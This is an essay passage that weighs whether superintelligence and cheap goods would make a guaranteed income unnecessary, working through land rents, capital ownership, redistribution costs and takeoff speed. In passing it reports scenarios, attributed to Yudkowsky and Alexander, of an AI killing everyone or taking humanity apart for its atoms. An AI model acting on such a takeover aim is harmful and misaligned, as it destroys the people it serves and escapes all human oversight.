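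Still, in the second row's scenario, anyone with modest savings could retire on them. Someone who gave away $20,000 a year could support a hundred people, so Corbin's compassionate rich would not have to be unusually compassionate or rich. Taelin's conclusion would be nearly right, because almost nobody would need a government to guarantee them an income. A few people with no savings, friends or benefactors would still need someone to guarantee them one.

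The guarantee would also be cheap. At $68 billion, it would take about 1 percent of current US government spending, provided the government could still collect something like its present revenue. Falling prices would therefore weaken both the need for a guaranteed income and the main practical objection to it, its cost. Something similar has been happening slowly for decades. Widerquist, citing work with Jack Rossbach, estimates that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the US would cost 2.67 percent of national output, down from more than 9 percent half a century ago. (This is far below Hoynes and Rothstein's $3 trillion, presumably because it leaves out payments that people would hand straight back in tax.) Growth has made the guarantee much more affordable, but millions of Americans are still poor enough to benefit from it.

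In the third row, the land alone costs $4,000, so the basket would cost that much even if everything else in it were free. Savings of $10,000 would run out in the third year. Most people without wages would then need a regular income, even though the shops were full of goods at a hundredth of their old prices.

Falling prices would hurt anyone in debt. A $300,000 mortgage equals the cost of 15 years of the basket at the old prices, but 1,500 years of it at $200 a year. A borrower whose wages had stopped or fallen along with prices could not repay the loan, and might lose their home even though goods were cheap. Governments could cancel or reduce such debts, but that would require a deliberate policy.

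### Land and wages

The third row assumes that land keeps its old price. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives reasons to think that people who live on wages could find it further and further out of reach. Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers at every task. The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

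Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is total output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and show how strongly each input affects output. Labour includes AGIs as well as people, because they can do the same jobs. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is aY/L. For the same reason, the rent on a unit of land is cY/W.

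As an invented example, suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. AGIs increase the supply of labour a hundredfold and build enough factories and machines to increase capital a hundredfold too. The supply of land is fixed, and technology stays the same. Output rises about 63-fold, but because labour has risen 100-fold, each worker's wage buys 37 percent less than before. Land rents rise 63-fold along with output, so a day's wage rents 99 percent less land.

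Better technology raises wages. If A, the level of technology, also rose tenfold, a worker could buy about six times as many goods as at the start. But the worker could still rent only a hundredth as much land, because in this formula technology raises rents and wages in the same proportion.

People need land for food and housing, and AGIs need it for computers and power plants. Barnett describes a future in which a growing population of AGIs bids up the price of land until a human worker cannot earn enough to eat. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starved and employers had to compete for the rest. With AGIs available to do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running one, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

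A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. AGIs would do best to concentrate on the work where their advantage over people is greatest, which leaves some work for people. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it guarantees only that people gain something by working, not that they gain enough to live on.

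Barnett is less certain about the timing. Wages might rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AGIs would also speed up invention, and the benefits could outweigh the shortage of land. That cannot last forever, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, but these estimates do not come from the formula.

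The formula is also pessimistic in fixing c at 0.1, which gives landowners a tenth of all output however good technology becomes. In reality, people can substitute for land by building taller, and a superintelligence might grow food indoors on a small fraction of the space that farms now use. If such substitutes improve quickly enough, the landowners' share will shrink, and so will the $4,000 in the basket. Whether someone with no income can afford to live therefore depends on whether AI reduces the land a person needs faster than it raises the rent.

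Barnett's argument is about wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have income from investments, government payments or charity. Both this argument and the falling-price argument start from machines that can do all the work, but in Barnett's version most people still need an income, which has to come from something other than work.

### How much energy is there?

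Energy is far less limited than land on Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts per person if shared equally among 8.2 billion people. All of humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so each person's share would be about 2,300 times that total.

This is a physical limit, and reaching it would require surrounding the Sun with collectors. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. That is still about 21 million watts per person, roughly 8,700 times what the average person now uses, although much of it falls on oceans, forests and farmland. Waste heat is a tighter limit for anyone who stays on the planet. If people used 60 times as much energy as now and got it from fusion or from collectors in space, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth nearly as strongly as human activity does today.

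The figures show that the Solar System has enough energy for everyone to live well, since a human body runs on about 100 watts. But the price of energy depends on demand, and a growing population of AIs could use all of it. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the entire output of the Sun in about 44 years. The 2,300-fold share is also an average, like the six-billionth share of the Solar System in 2001. Each person would get that much if the Sun's output were divided equally, which markets do not tend to do.

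### Penthouses and longer lives

When people on X asked Musk how everyone could afford luxuries, he replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build everyone a large flat with expensive fittings and a roof terrace, but they could not put everyone on the top floor of the same building overlooking Central Park. The view is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on other people not having it.

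In December, Musk pointed out that even the richest person in the world cannot buy a better phone than other people have. A phone design costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so the maker earns the most by selling the same phone to hundreds of millions of people. More goods might become like phones, but the best beachfront house will not, because there is only one. If everyone became ten times richer, bids for it would rise about tenfold and the same person would probably still buy it.

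The scarcity of positional goods mostly isn't a reason to guarantee anyone an income. People can live well without the best house on the beach, and if the government gave them all more money to bid for it, they would only drive up the price. But a few positional goods matter even to people who don't care about status. In a lawsuit, for example, a free AI lawyer is of limited use if the other side can afford a much better one.

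McCluskey objected in 2001 that the list of necessities would grow along with wealth. This objection is more troubling because it is mainly about staying alive. One of McCluskey's examples was cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. McCluskey wrote that it was easy to imagine a better method soon appearing at a higher price. Someone whose guaranteed income covered only food and rent would have to do without it. McCluskey also thought that being among the first to upload, or to settle another solar system, might be worth more than any advantage wealth had ever brought, and that people who did not enhance their minds would become "anachronisms".

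Part of the link that McCluskey saw between wealth and long life exists because healthy people find it easier to earn money, so the link does not prove that a second billion buys a billionaire extra years. But suppose that a superintelligence discovers a treatment that adds 50 years to a healthy life, and that the treatment remains expensive for a decade. Even if food were free, someone who died in that decade because they could not afford the treatment would lose far more than someone who could not afford a view of Central Park.

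McCluskey used this to argue against a guaranteed income, saying that people sympathetic to the poor would keep adding items to the guarantee until taxpayers refused to pay for more. If that is right, the falling-price argument also fails, because people would still need money for whatever had not yet become cheap. The problem is more serious the longer new necessities stay expensive. Most of a drug's cost, for example, comes from discovering and testing it, and each further dose is often cheap to make. If AI did the discovering, the price could fall quickly once patents or secrecy no longer protected the seller.

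### Anoxistan

Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had expected a hard takeoff to solve the problem, told a parable in 2024 about how a society can be rich in almost everything and still have poor people. In the imaginary country of Anoxistan, good food and public transport are free, and anyone who cannot afford better housing gets a free flat of 1,000 square metres. But the air is mostly carbon dioxide, and people have to buy their oxygen. The middle class works 40 hours a week to buy enough. Poorer people work 60 hours for bosses who abuse them, avoid exercise because it uses oxygen, and breathe shallowly so that their children can have more.

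Yudkowsky argued that people can own more clothes than a medieval noble and still be poor if they are short of a single necessity. He thought this had happened in real life. Productivity has risen about a hundredfold since most people were peasant farmers, yet some people still work to exhaustion at jobs they hate because they cannot otherwise get by. He suspected that some force he did not understand keeps restoring poverty. He doubted that a universal basic income would overcome it, since the rise in productivity was a much bigger change and had not done so.

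He was arguing about basic income, but the parable counts at least as strongly against the claim that cheap goods would make an income unnecessary. The third row of the table describes a mild version of Anoxistan, with land in place of oxygen.

Readers raised several good objections to Yudkowsky's parable, some of them about the facts. One pointed out that the average American worker's hours had fallen from about 2,000 a year in 1950 to about 1,760, and that much of the work had become less dangerous and unpleasant. Others added that fewer than a tenth of American workers put in 60 hours a week, and that those who do tend to earn more than average. Long hours are a poor measure of desperation, because many people work them to afford things they could do without. The critics were right about this, but the parable's main point still holds, since someone can be desperate on 30 hours a week if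 no employer offers more.

A European reader observed that in many parts of Europe nobody has to work 60 hours a week to send a child to a safe school, and that some parents there don't work at all and their children still get an education. If countries with similar technology have such different amounts of hardship, their laws and institutions are a more likely cause than a mysterious force. On this view, poverty survived the hundredfold rise partly because some governments did too little about it, which is an argument for a guaranteed income.

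The strongest reply in favor of the falling-price argument is that productivity never rose a hundredfold in every kind of work. People have become much better at making cloth and growing wheat, but one adult can look after about as many small children as in 1700. On this account, poverty persisted because some necessities hardly got cheaper. A superintelligence with capable robots could do work that earlier machines could not, such as looking after children, nursing the sick and teaching, so it might lower the prices that earlier progress left high. If so, the past few centuries are a poor guide to what would follow a hard takeoff.

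It applies better to land. Several readers suggested that Yudkowsky's mysterious force was rent, as the American economist Henry George had explained in 1879. When people in a city become more productive, they can pay more to live there, and landlords raise the rent until much of the gain is gone. Yudkowsky himself expected a basic income to raise San Francisco rents by its full amount almost immediately. Barnett replied that San Francisco is unusual. Across the United States, builders put up more homes when prices rise, and most Americans, including most poor ones, probably have more and better housing than their grandparents had at the same age.

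Robots would make building much cheaper, which strengthens Barnett's reply wherever the law allows new homes and there is land for them. Elsewhere, cheap goods could make housing less affordable for people with no income. In the invented example, suppose a tenant still has $20,000 a year after everything except land has become 99 percent cheaper. The rest of the basket now costs $160 instead of $16,000, so the tenant can offer a landlord up to $19,840 instead of $4,000. Someone with no income would have to compete with such tenants for a home in the same city.

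## Would the new wealth reach people who own nothing?

Someone whose wages have disappeared can live on income from property, government payments, or gifts. If a takeoff made goods plentiful, but the law still protected private property and no government guaranteed an income, people with enough property would do very well, but those with none would still need somebody to give them something, however cheap goods had become.

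### Who would receive the income

National income goes either to people for their work or to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the owners' share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. If workers' share falls towards zero, the owners' share rises towards 100 percent, and people's income depends on what they own.

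Ownership is much more concentrated than wages. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42 percent held no shares at all. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares that households own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 percent |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent |
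| Next 40 percent | 6 percent |
| Poorest half | 1 percent |

If households received the whole national income in these proportions, the average household in the richest 1 percent would get 54 times the national average, while the average household in the poorest half would get a fiftieth of the national average.

Many poorer families own a home, but that may not give them a share of the new wealth. A cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to make robots, chips or energy. Most of its price comes from the building and from being near other people, since the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Meanwhile, some of the companies that stand to gain most from AI don't sell shares to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

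### Hammers and hands

Trammell and Patel borrow their framework from the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that fortunes keep growing relative to everyone else's income until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks them up. The rich save a larger share of their income and get better returns, because they can hire better advisers and make investments closed to small savers.

"Capital in the 22nd Century" argues that Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to keep growing as the rich accumulate capital. Two workers get much less use out of a third hammer than out of the first two. As capital accumulates, each piece of it therefore earns less, while workers earn more because they are better equipped. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this picture, at least for the United States. But once machines can run, repair and build other machines,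 capital no longer needs workers to be useful, and its accumulation stops reducing inequality in this way.

Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In a standard model,

owners' income / workers' income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the stock of machines, L is human work, and c is a constant. AIs count as machines here, but as labour in Barnett's formula. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so adding machines reduces their owners' share of income. If σ is above 1, adding machines increases it. For example, suppose workers start with 60 percent of income and the number of machines per worker then rises a hundredfold.

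| | Workers hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | Workers easy to replace (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.7 times as large | 21 times as large |
| Labour share | 99 percent | 13 percent |
| Wages | 2.7 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Owners' total income | Falls by 97 percent | 46 times as large |

In the right-hand column, wages more than quadruple even though the labour share collapses, because total output has grown so much. So a falling labour share doesn't by itself make people poor, provided they can work. But Barnett's warning about wages below subsistence still applies.

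The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), he argues that this requires one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people at every task, or capital accumulates forever because its return never falls below what investors demand. The second condition is hard to meet when equipment goes out of date quickly. AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so their owner must earn that much to cover the loss, plus the 3 to 5 percent that Albrecht assumes savers want in return for waiting. If returns drop below that total, investors stop adding machines and the labour share settles above zero.

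This is a good objection to the inference that workers will earn nothing because AI replaces many of them. It is weaker after a hard takeoff, because a superintelligence with good robots comes close to meeting the first condition. The remaining work would be work that customers want a human to do.

If the labour share does approach zero, Trammell and Patel expect the gaps between owners to keep widening. If one fortune grows 20 percent a year and another grows 15 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 16 years. Eventually nearly everything would belong to whoever started out richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk, or to their heirs.

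The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Dos Capital* why anyone should mind if one man has a nice apartment and another has the Andromeda galaxy. One reason, which Mowshowitz accepts, is that great wealth turns into political power. But he is right that inequality alone doesn't mean anyone needs a guaranteed income. The case for a guarantee rests on people who would lack even an apartment.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology business writer Ben Thompson reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and asks whether it matters who owns the robots once "every material desire is already met". This reasoning doesn't explain how people who own nothing would get what the robots make. Even if robots could build a house for everyone, their owners would decide who gets one, and people with no money couldn't buy one.

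### Two standard answers

A year before Trammell and Patel, the blogger L Rudolf L doubted two common answers to this problem in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). One is that governments will introduce something like a universal basic income. The other is that superintelligence will follow soon after AI takes over the work and, if it is aligned with humanity's interests, will give everybody whatever they want.

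He objects to the second answer because even enormous abundance is finite, so somebody has to decide who gets what. Unless a single AI plans the whole economy, many parties will trade with one another and will need prices and money to do so. On this view, a hard takeoff makes money unnecessary only if it also produces a controlling AI, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 argument.

He agrees that a basic income could keep everyone comfortable, but he doubts whether states would go on looking after people whose work they no longer needed. He also doubts that it would let people without wealth compete with those who have it. At present, money is surprisingly bad at buying results. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX overtook it with less money and better people. Talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever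 pays most. An AI can be copied, so anyone with enough computers could have as many brilliant employees as they liked. Money would then buy more than it ever has, and gifted people without it could no longer beat mediocre people who had plenty.

L Rudolf L doesn't expect politics to reduce inequality. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which found that large reductions have nearly always come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In his best case, society resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, and nobody's position in it ever changes.

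Much of this is a complaint about lost ambition, which a guaranteed income wouldn't restore. But the problem also affects people who own nothing. Today they can acquire property by working. If their work has no market value, they will still own nothing each year unless they receive a gift or a public payment.

The blogger Scott Alexander's January 2025 reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, lists eight ways the prediction might fail. AI might kill everyone. It might rule so benevolently that property stopped mattering, though Alexander thinks companies are more likely to build an AI that obeys them than one that follows its own moral judgement. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them might be less tolerant of immortal ones who do nothing.

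Some of Alexander's other suggestions help only people who already have an income. He imagines that everyone gets a basic income of $50,000 while investments grow a thousandfold in a year. A year later, anyone who had invested half of it would have $25 million. He also suggests that a basic income might buy enough computing power for a person to live in any virtual world they liked. Both ideas depend on the payment that L Rudolf L was unsure people would keep getting.

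Alexander suggests that space settlement could benefit people without property even if there were no basic income. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so a billionaire who wanted a populated planet would have to attract settlers, probably by offering them a good life. That would give people without property some bargaining power. They would lose it if the rich preferred to fill their planets with their own descendants or with people designed to order, two possibilities Alexander mentions.

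### Could small owners keep up?

A year later, Alexander tried to calm well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass". He wrote in *Open Thread 415* (2026) that if the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. That is true if the shares grow as fast as the economy and their owner doesn't have to sell them to cover living expenses before then.

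Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, commented on Trammell and Patel's essay that humans' share of all capital would more likely fall to roughly zero, and cited an argument by Beren Millidge, another AI researcher.

Millidge compares people who own capital today with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats became minor players within a century or two, in many countries without any violence, even though they began with most of the wealth, ran the governments, and seemed well placed to own the new industries, which needed huge investments. Most of the growth came from new firms, which often started small and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so landowners had little chance to buy in. Landowners knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of a farmer's surplus, but they had no idea what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept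 most of the gain. Today's shareholders would know even less about companies run by AIs that think faster than they do.

Existing owners' losses compound. If they start with all capital and keep a fraction r of their share each time a new generation of firms replaces the last, they own rⁿ of all capital after n rounds. With r at 99 percent, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks r is probably below 50 percent, and at 50 percent they would own less than a thousandth after ten rounds. In this scenario, much of the rest goes to AIs that trade and invest on their own account.

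Millidge's argument is about relative wealth. If the economy grew tenfold each round while an owner's share of it halved, the owner would still become five times richer each round. Millidge thinks people might live in great abundance while owning almost none of the economy. The danger comes when AIs compete with people for something both need, such as land or energy, because a small share of total wealth then buys less and less of it.

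The comparison also depends on AIs being able to own things. If the law forbids it, the gains would go to the people who found or control the new firms. Trammell and Patel assume that AI entrepreneurs would themselves be property that people pass on to their children. They therefore expect today's ranking of fortunes to become fixed, while Millidge expects it to break down. A person who starts with no property would get nothing from either outcome.

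### One percent would be enough

Optimists can accept most of this and still deny that anyone need be poor. Let Y be the world's output today and N its population, so that the average income is Y/N. If output grows by a factor of k, the total becomes kY. Giving everyone today's average income then costs

N × (Y/N) = Y

which is 1/k of the new total. If k is 100, which Alexander considers growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, 1 percent is enough. If k is a million, his figure for an economy that spans the Solar System, 0.0001 percent is enough. Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so these targets look easy.

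If output grows k-fold and the population grows p-fold, giving everyone today's average income takes p/k of total output. This could become a problem if uploaded people copy themselves. Today's average is also a low standard for anyone in a rich country, since world output in 2017 was about $11,000 per person. If the population stays the same, a floor of F dollars per person takes F/(k × today's average) of total output.

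Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, work out a more generous case, in which every person on Earth gets $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment, for 5 percent of world output. Paying $40,000 to the 7.6 billion people then alive would cost about $300 trillion. For that to be 5 percent, world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 75 times its 2017 level, or about 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the roughly six doublings required would take about 200 years. If output doubled every year or even every month, as Hanson thinks possible after human-level AI, they would take about six years or six months.

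Growth of this size would also help people who own a little. In the example based on American shareholdings, the average household in the poorest half received a fiftieth of the average income. After hundredfold growth, a fiftieth of the new average is twice today's average, so that household would be comfortable without gifts from anyone. Alexander's advice to people with modest savings is therefore sound unless their shares fall far behind the economy. But many households in the poorest half own no shares, so they would still receive no income from them.

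The calculation shows that sharing would be cheap, whoever owned the machines. It covers only the cost, so it isn't evidence that the owners would share.

Growth since 1820 is a rough test of whether new wealth reaches everyone. By the Maddison Project's estimates, the world economy was about 100 times larger in 2018 than in 1820, with a little over seven times as many people. Giving everyone alive in 2018 the average income of 1820, around $3 a day, would have taken about 7 percent of output, and topping up only those below it would have taken much less. Yet by the World Bank's count, about 800 million people still live on less than $3 a day. The proportion of people that poor has fallen enormously since 1820, but most families escaped poverty by earning more, which they could not do if nobody needed their work.

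### Who would give?

Alexander does expect people to share. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from January 2026, he noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. He joked that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the reader would at worst own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He later said more seriously that many people who are getting rich from AI have shown interest in giving once the great growth has happened, and that he expects charity and government together to reach the 1 percent.

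Whether a few generous people would be enough depends on k. Suppose capital earns all income, and one person owns 0.1 percent of the world's capital and so receives 0.1 percent of world output. If k is 100, ten such people would have to give away their entire incomes to provide everyone with today's average income. If k is a million, one such person could do it with 0.1 percent of their income. L Rudolf L similarly estimates that if American billionaires' fortunes grew about 70,000-fold, 1 percent of that wealth could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

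So after astronomical growth, even one of Corbin's compassionate rich could support everybody. After only hundredfold growth, many donors would have to act together, and each would be tempted to leave the giving to the others.

The 2 percent and 25 percent that Americans share now also may not last if wages disappear. A good deal of charity goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and much of it would not reach someone who needed rent money. Much of what the government redistributes comes from taxes on earnings, and that revenue would disappear with the wages.

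Promises to share future wealth can also change as the wealth gets closer. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment, with all further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander guessed that the plan was to pay out most of that profit as a basic income, and considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. In December 2024 the company announced that it wanted a more ordinary structure, and in October 2025 it dropped the cap and left the nonprofit with a stake of about a quarter.

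Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how private giving might sustain itself. In their scenario, the owners of the robots need one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only with owners who make a yearly payment to the rest of the population. No law would have to enforce this. But the owners could renegotiate, or a shock could disrupt the arrangement, and the people who lived on the payments would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

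Bostrom and colleagues argue that because sharing would be so cheap, we should make sure it happens. In a poor country, a government that spends 0.1 percent of output on a good cause achieves little more than one that spends nothing. In an extremely rich country, 0.1 percent might be enough to give everyone an excellent life, and raising it to 10 percent might matter less than providing the first 0.1 percent. They call this small but dependable generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They recommend it as a goal but don't predict that it will happen. If they are right, growth strengthens the case for a guaranteed income, since the guarantee becomes cheaper and people without property lose more if nobody gives.

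### Countries without an AI company

Most people live in countries with no leading AI company. A guaranteed income in the United States would not go to people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, and their governments could not easily tax an American company's profits to fund their own.

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries had plenty of workers who lacked good equipment, so importing machines and know-how made those workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a company gains nothing by putting its factory where wages are low. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Bangladesh, which earns more than 80 percent of its export income from clothing, would lose its main way of paying for imports once robots could sew for less.

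Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

People in a country left out of the new economy could in principle carry on as before, growing food and trading with one another. Cheap imported medicines and solar panels might even make them better off than they are now. This limits how bad things could get, as long as outsiders don't buy up the land. It offers less protection to city dwellers whose wages depend on exports, and it would leave people poor when the world could lift them out of poverty for a fraction of a percent of its output.

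People who own nothing might not be able to move to a richer country. L Rudolf L notes that rich countries admit immigrants largely because the economy gains from their work, and that few governments would extend a basic income to foreigners. He fears a global caste system based on country of birth. Only about 13 percent of people live in liberal democracies, so many of the others could not count on voting for a share even if their government became rich.

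Foreign aid shows that sharing the new wealth could be cheap but is not certain. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income, or roughly $210 billion. If their economies grew a hundredfold and they kept giving the same fraction, aid would come to about $3,000 a year for each of the roughly 7 billion people elsewhere, enough to end extreme poverty. But donors gave a smaller fraction in 2024 than in 2023, and in 2025 the United States, though richer than ever, closed its main aid agency.

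Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in these countries are owed a share of the benefits as a matter of fairness, not charity. Building superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If it goes badly, she may die with everybody else, and nobody could compensate her afterwards, so she should get part of the benefit if it goes well. Bostrom and colleagues call this principle "universal benefit", and it applies to everyone alive at the time of the transition.

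They also appeal to self-interest. While nobody knows which country or company will build superintelligence first, everyone has a reason to agree that the winner will share, because most people would prefer a guaranteed modest fortune to a gamble on an immense one. The first version of their paper dates from 2016, when the winner was harder to guess. In late 2026 nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, which makes such an agreement less attractive to those two governments and more attractive to the rest of the world.

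## How much depends on the speed of the transition?

The bridge argument for a guaranteed income is that people who have lost their wages need something to live on during the transition, whatever happens afterward. It applies even if goods become plentiful after a takeoff and somebody shares them out. Atkins made this argument in 2001 when she asked what people should do in the meantime. Its strength depends on how long the transition lasts.

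### Getting through phase two

Paul Hughes, another member of the Extropians list, had asked the same question in April 1998. He described three phases: the present, a period of advanced automation that would take people's jobs, and the age of nanotechnology. He wanted the list's believers in free markets to explain how most people would survive "the transition". After several days of argument on two mailing lists, he complained that none of them had done so. They had told him that people would have to work very hard until the end, or that compassionate transhumans might help as the Singularity approached.

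He asked how a market could support a large leisured class, and told anyone who thought people would have to keep working not to reply. That made the challenge hard to meet, because it excluded the answer that has mostly been right in the 28 years since, that other jobs would replace the ones machines took.

Broderick made his 1998 case for a guaranteed income in reply to this challenge. He quoted Cyert and Jacobs's claim that a guarantee would let companies afford long training programmes, because they would no longer have to pay trainees a substantial wage. He expected the run-up to the Spike to deepen existing problems but also make them easier to solve, presumably because the machines that took people's jobs would produce more to share. But training helps only if the job still exists when the course ends, so a three-year nursing course makes sense at the start of a 15-year takeoff but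 not an 18-month one.

James Hughes, who taught health policy and ran the World Transhumanist Association, gave a fuller version in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (Hughes, 2003). He traced the idea to a letter that 34 American intellectuals sent to President Johnson in 1964. The signers thought automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and wanted every family to have an adequate income "as a matter of right". The sociologist Daniel Bell answered in 1965 that if automation caused widespread unemployment, productivity and unemployment would both rise across the whole economy. Hughes believed the United States was starting to fit this description in 2003, because it had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001 while productivity grew. But a recession can produce the same pattern for a few years, and American employment passed its earlier peak in 2005.

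The most practical idea in James Hughes's essay comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wanted to tax robot industries and use the money to lower the retirement age gradually until people drew a pension from birth. Pensions would then cover more people as automation advanced. This suits a slow takeoff. To lower the pension age from 67 to 18 over 15 years, a government would have to cut it by a little over three years every year. To do so over 18 months, the government would have to cut it by almost three years every month. Moravec's scheme also reaches young adults last, a serious fault if they are the first to lose work.

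### A household with three months' savings

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a household spends $4,000 a month and has $12,000 in savings. We assume for now that plentiful goods reach everyone on the day the takeoff ends. The household loses its wages at the start of the two shorter takeoffs, but in the 15-year takeoff it keeps them for ten years and saves another $400 a month.

| Length of takeoff | Months without wages | Months that savings cover | Shortfall |
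|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Less than one | 3 | None |
| 18 months | 18 | 3 | $60,000 |
| 15 years | 60 | 15 | $180,000 |

In the first row, the household barely notices. This row is Yudkowsky's third case from 2001, and if that case were certain, the bridge argument would fail.

The 15-year takeoff leaves the largest shortfall but also gives people the most time to respond. The family could save more, change occupation or vote for a guaranteed income. The 18-month takeoff gives them little chance to do any of this, and they run out of money 15 months too early. That takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards, but it fits within the "months or years" that Bostrom calls moderate. Somebody can therefore believe in very rapid progress and still have good reason to want a guaranteed income as a bridge.

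### Fast thinking and slow building

The table leaves out the time between AI becoming superintelligent and goods becoming plentiful. Wages can stop once AI can do the work, but goods become plentiful only after somebody has built the factories, power stations and houses. If building takes a fixed time, then the faster AI learns people's jobs, the longer the gap between wages stopping and goods becoming plentiful.

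Suppose that plenty requires a thousand times as many capable robots as exist on the day the takeoff ends, and that robots can build robots. The number of robots then has to double about ten times. If it doubles every week, that takes ten weeks and the household's savings last. If it doubles every month, the household ends up $28,000 short. If it doubles every year, the gap lasts ten years and the household ends up $468,000 short, far more than in the 15-year takeoff.

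Nobody knows which of these is closest. Yudkowsky expects self-replicating machines for which even a week would be slow. The computing power that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or doubled about every five months. If robots multiplied at that pace, ten doublings would take a little over four years and leave the household $196,000 short. Data centre construction was slower than that, because part of the growth in computing power came from better chips and longer training runs. The largest AI data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A superintelligence could presumably organise construction much better than people do, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for the first robots to make the next ones.

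This gap is less frightening than it looks, partly because a superintelligence with few robots would have plenty of manual work for people. It could talk an accountant through rewiring a house, and electricians might earn more than ever until the robots arrived. In that case, wages would stop for some people long before others.

Existing farms and houses would also still be there. The world already grows enough food for everybody, so if people suddenly lost their wages, they would be short of money, but the shops would be as full as before. Somebody could therefore support them before robots increased production. But that would mean sharing out roughly today's output, so the calculations in which 1 percent of a vastly larger economy is enough would not apply yet.

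### Which comes first, mass unemployment or superintelligence?

If superintelligence arrived while most people still had jobs, nobody would need a guaranteed income before the takeoff. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that superintelligence would arrive before most people lost their jobs. He wrote this while American unemployment was still high after the financial crisis.

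Yudkowsky began with the standard economic reply to fears about automation. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can produce fifteen of each, and everybody still has work. Something like this happened in rich countries as farmers went from 95 percent of the population to 2 percent. Yudkowsky accepted that displaced workers might stop finding new work if AI slowly surpassed the abilities of more and more people, until machines could do everything some people could do, and for less money.

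He doubted that the climb would be slow. Businesses take years to adopt a technology, but their delays would not hold back an AI that was rewriting its own code. He therefore guessed that AI would become superintelligent before moderately capable AI had time to push people out of the economy. He did not expect anyone to be left poor and jobless afterwards. Either everyone would live happily or the AI would take humanity apart for its atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". (As in 2001, this leaves out an AI that obeys a rich owner.)

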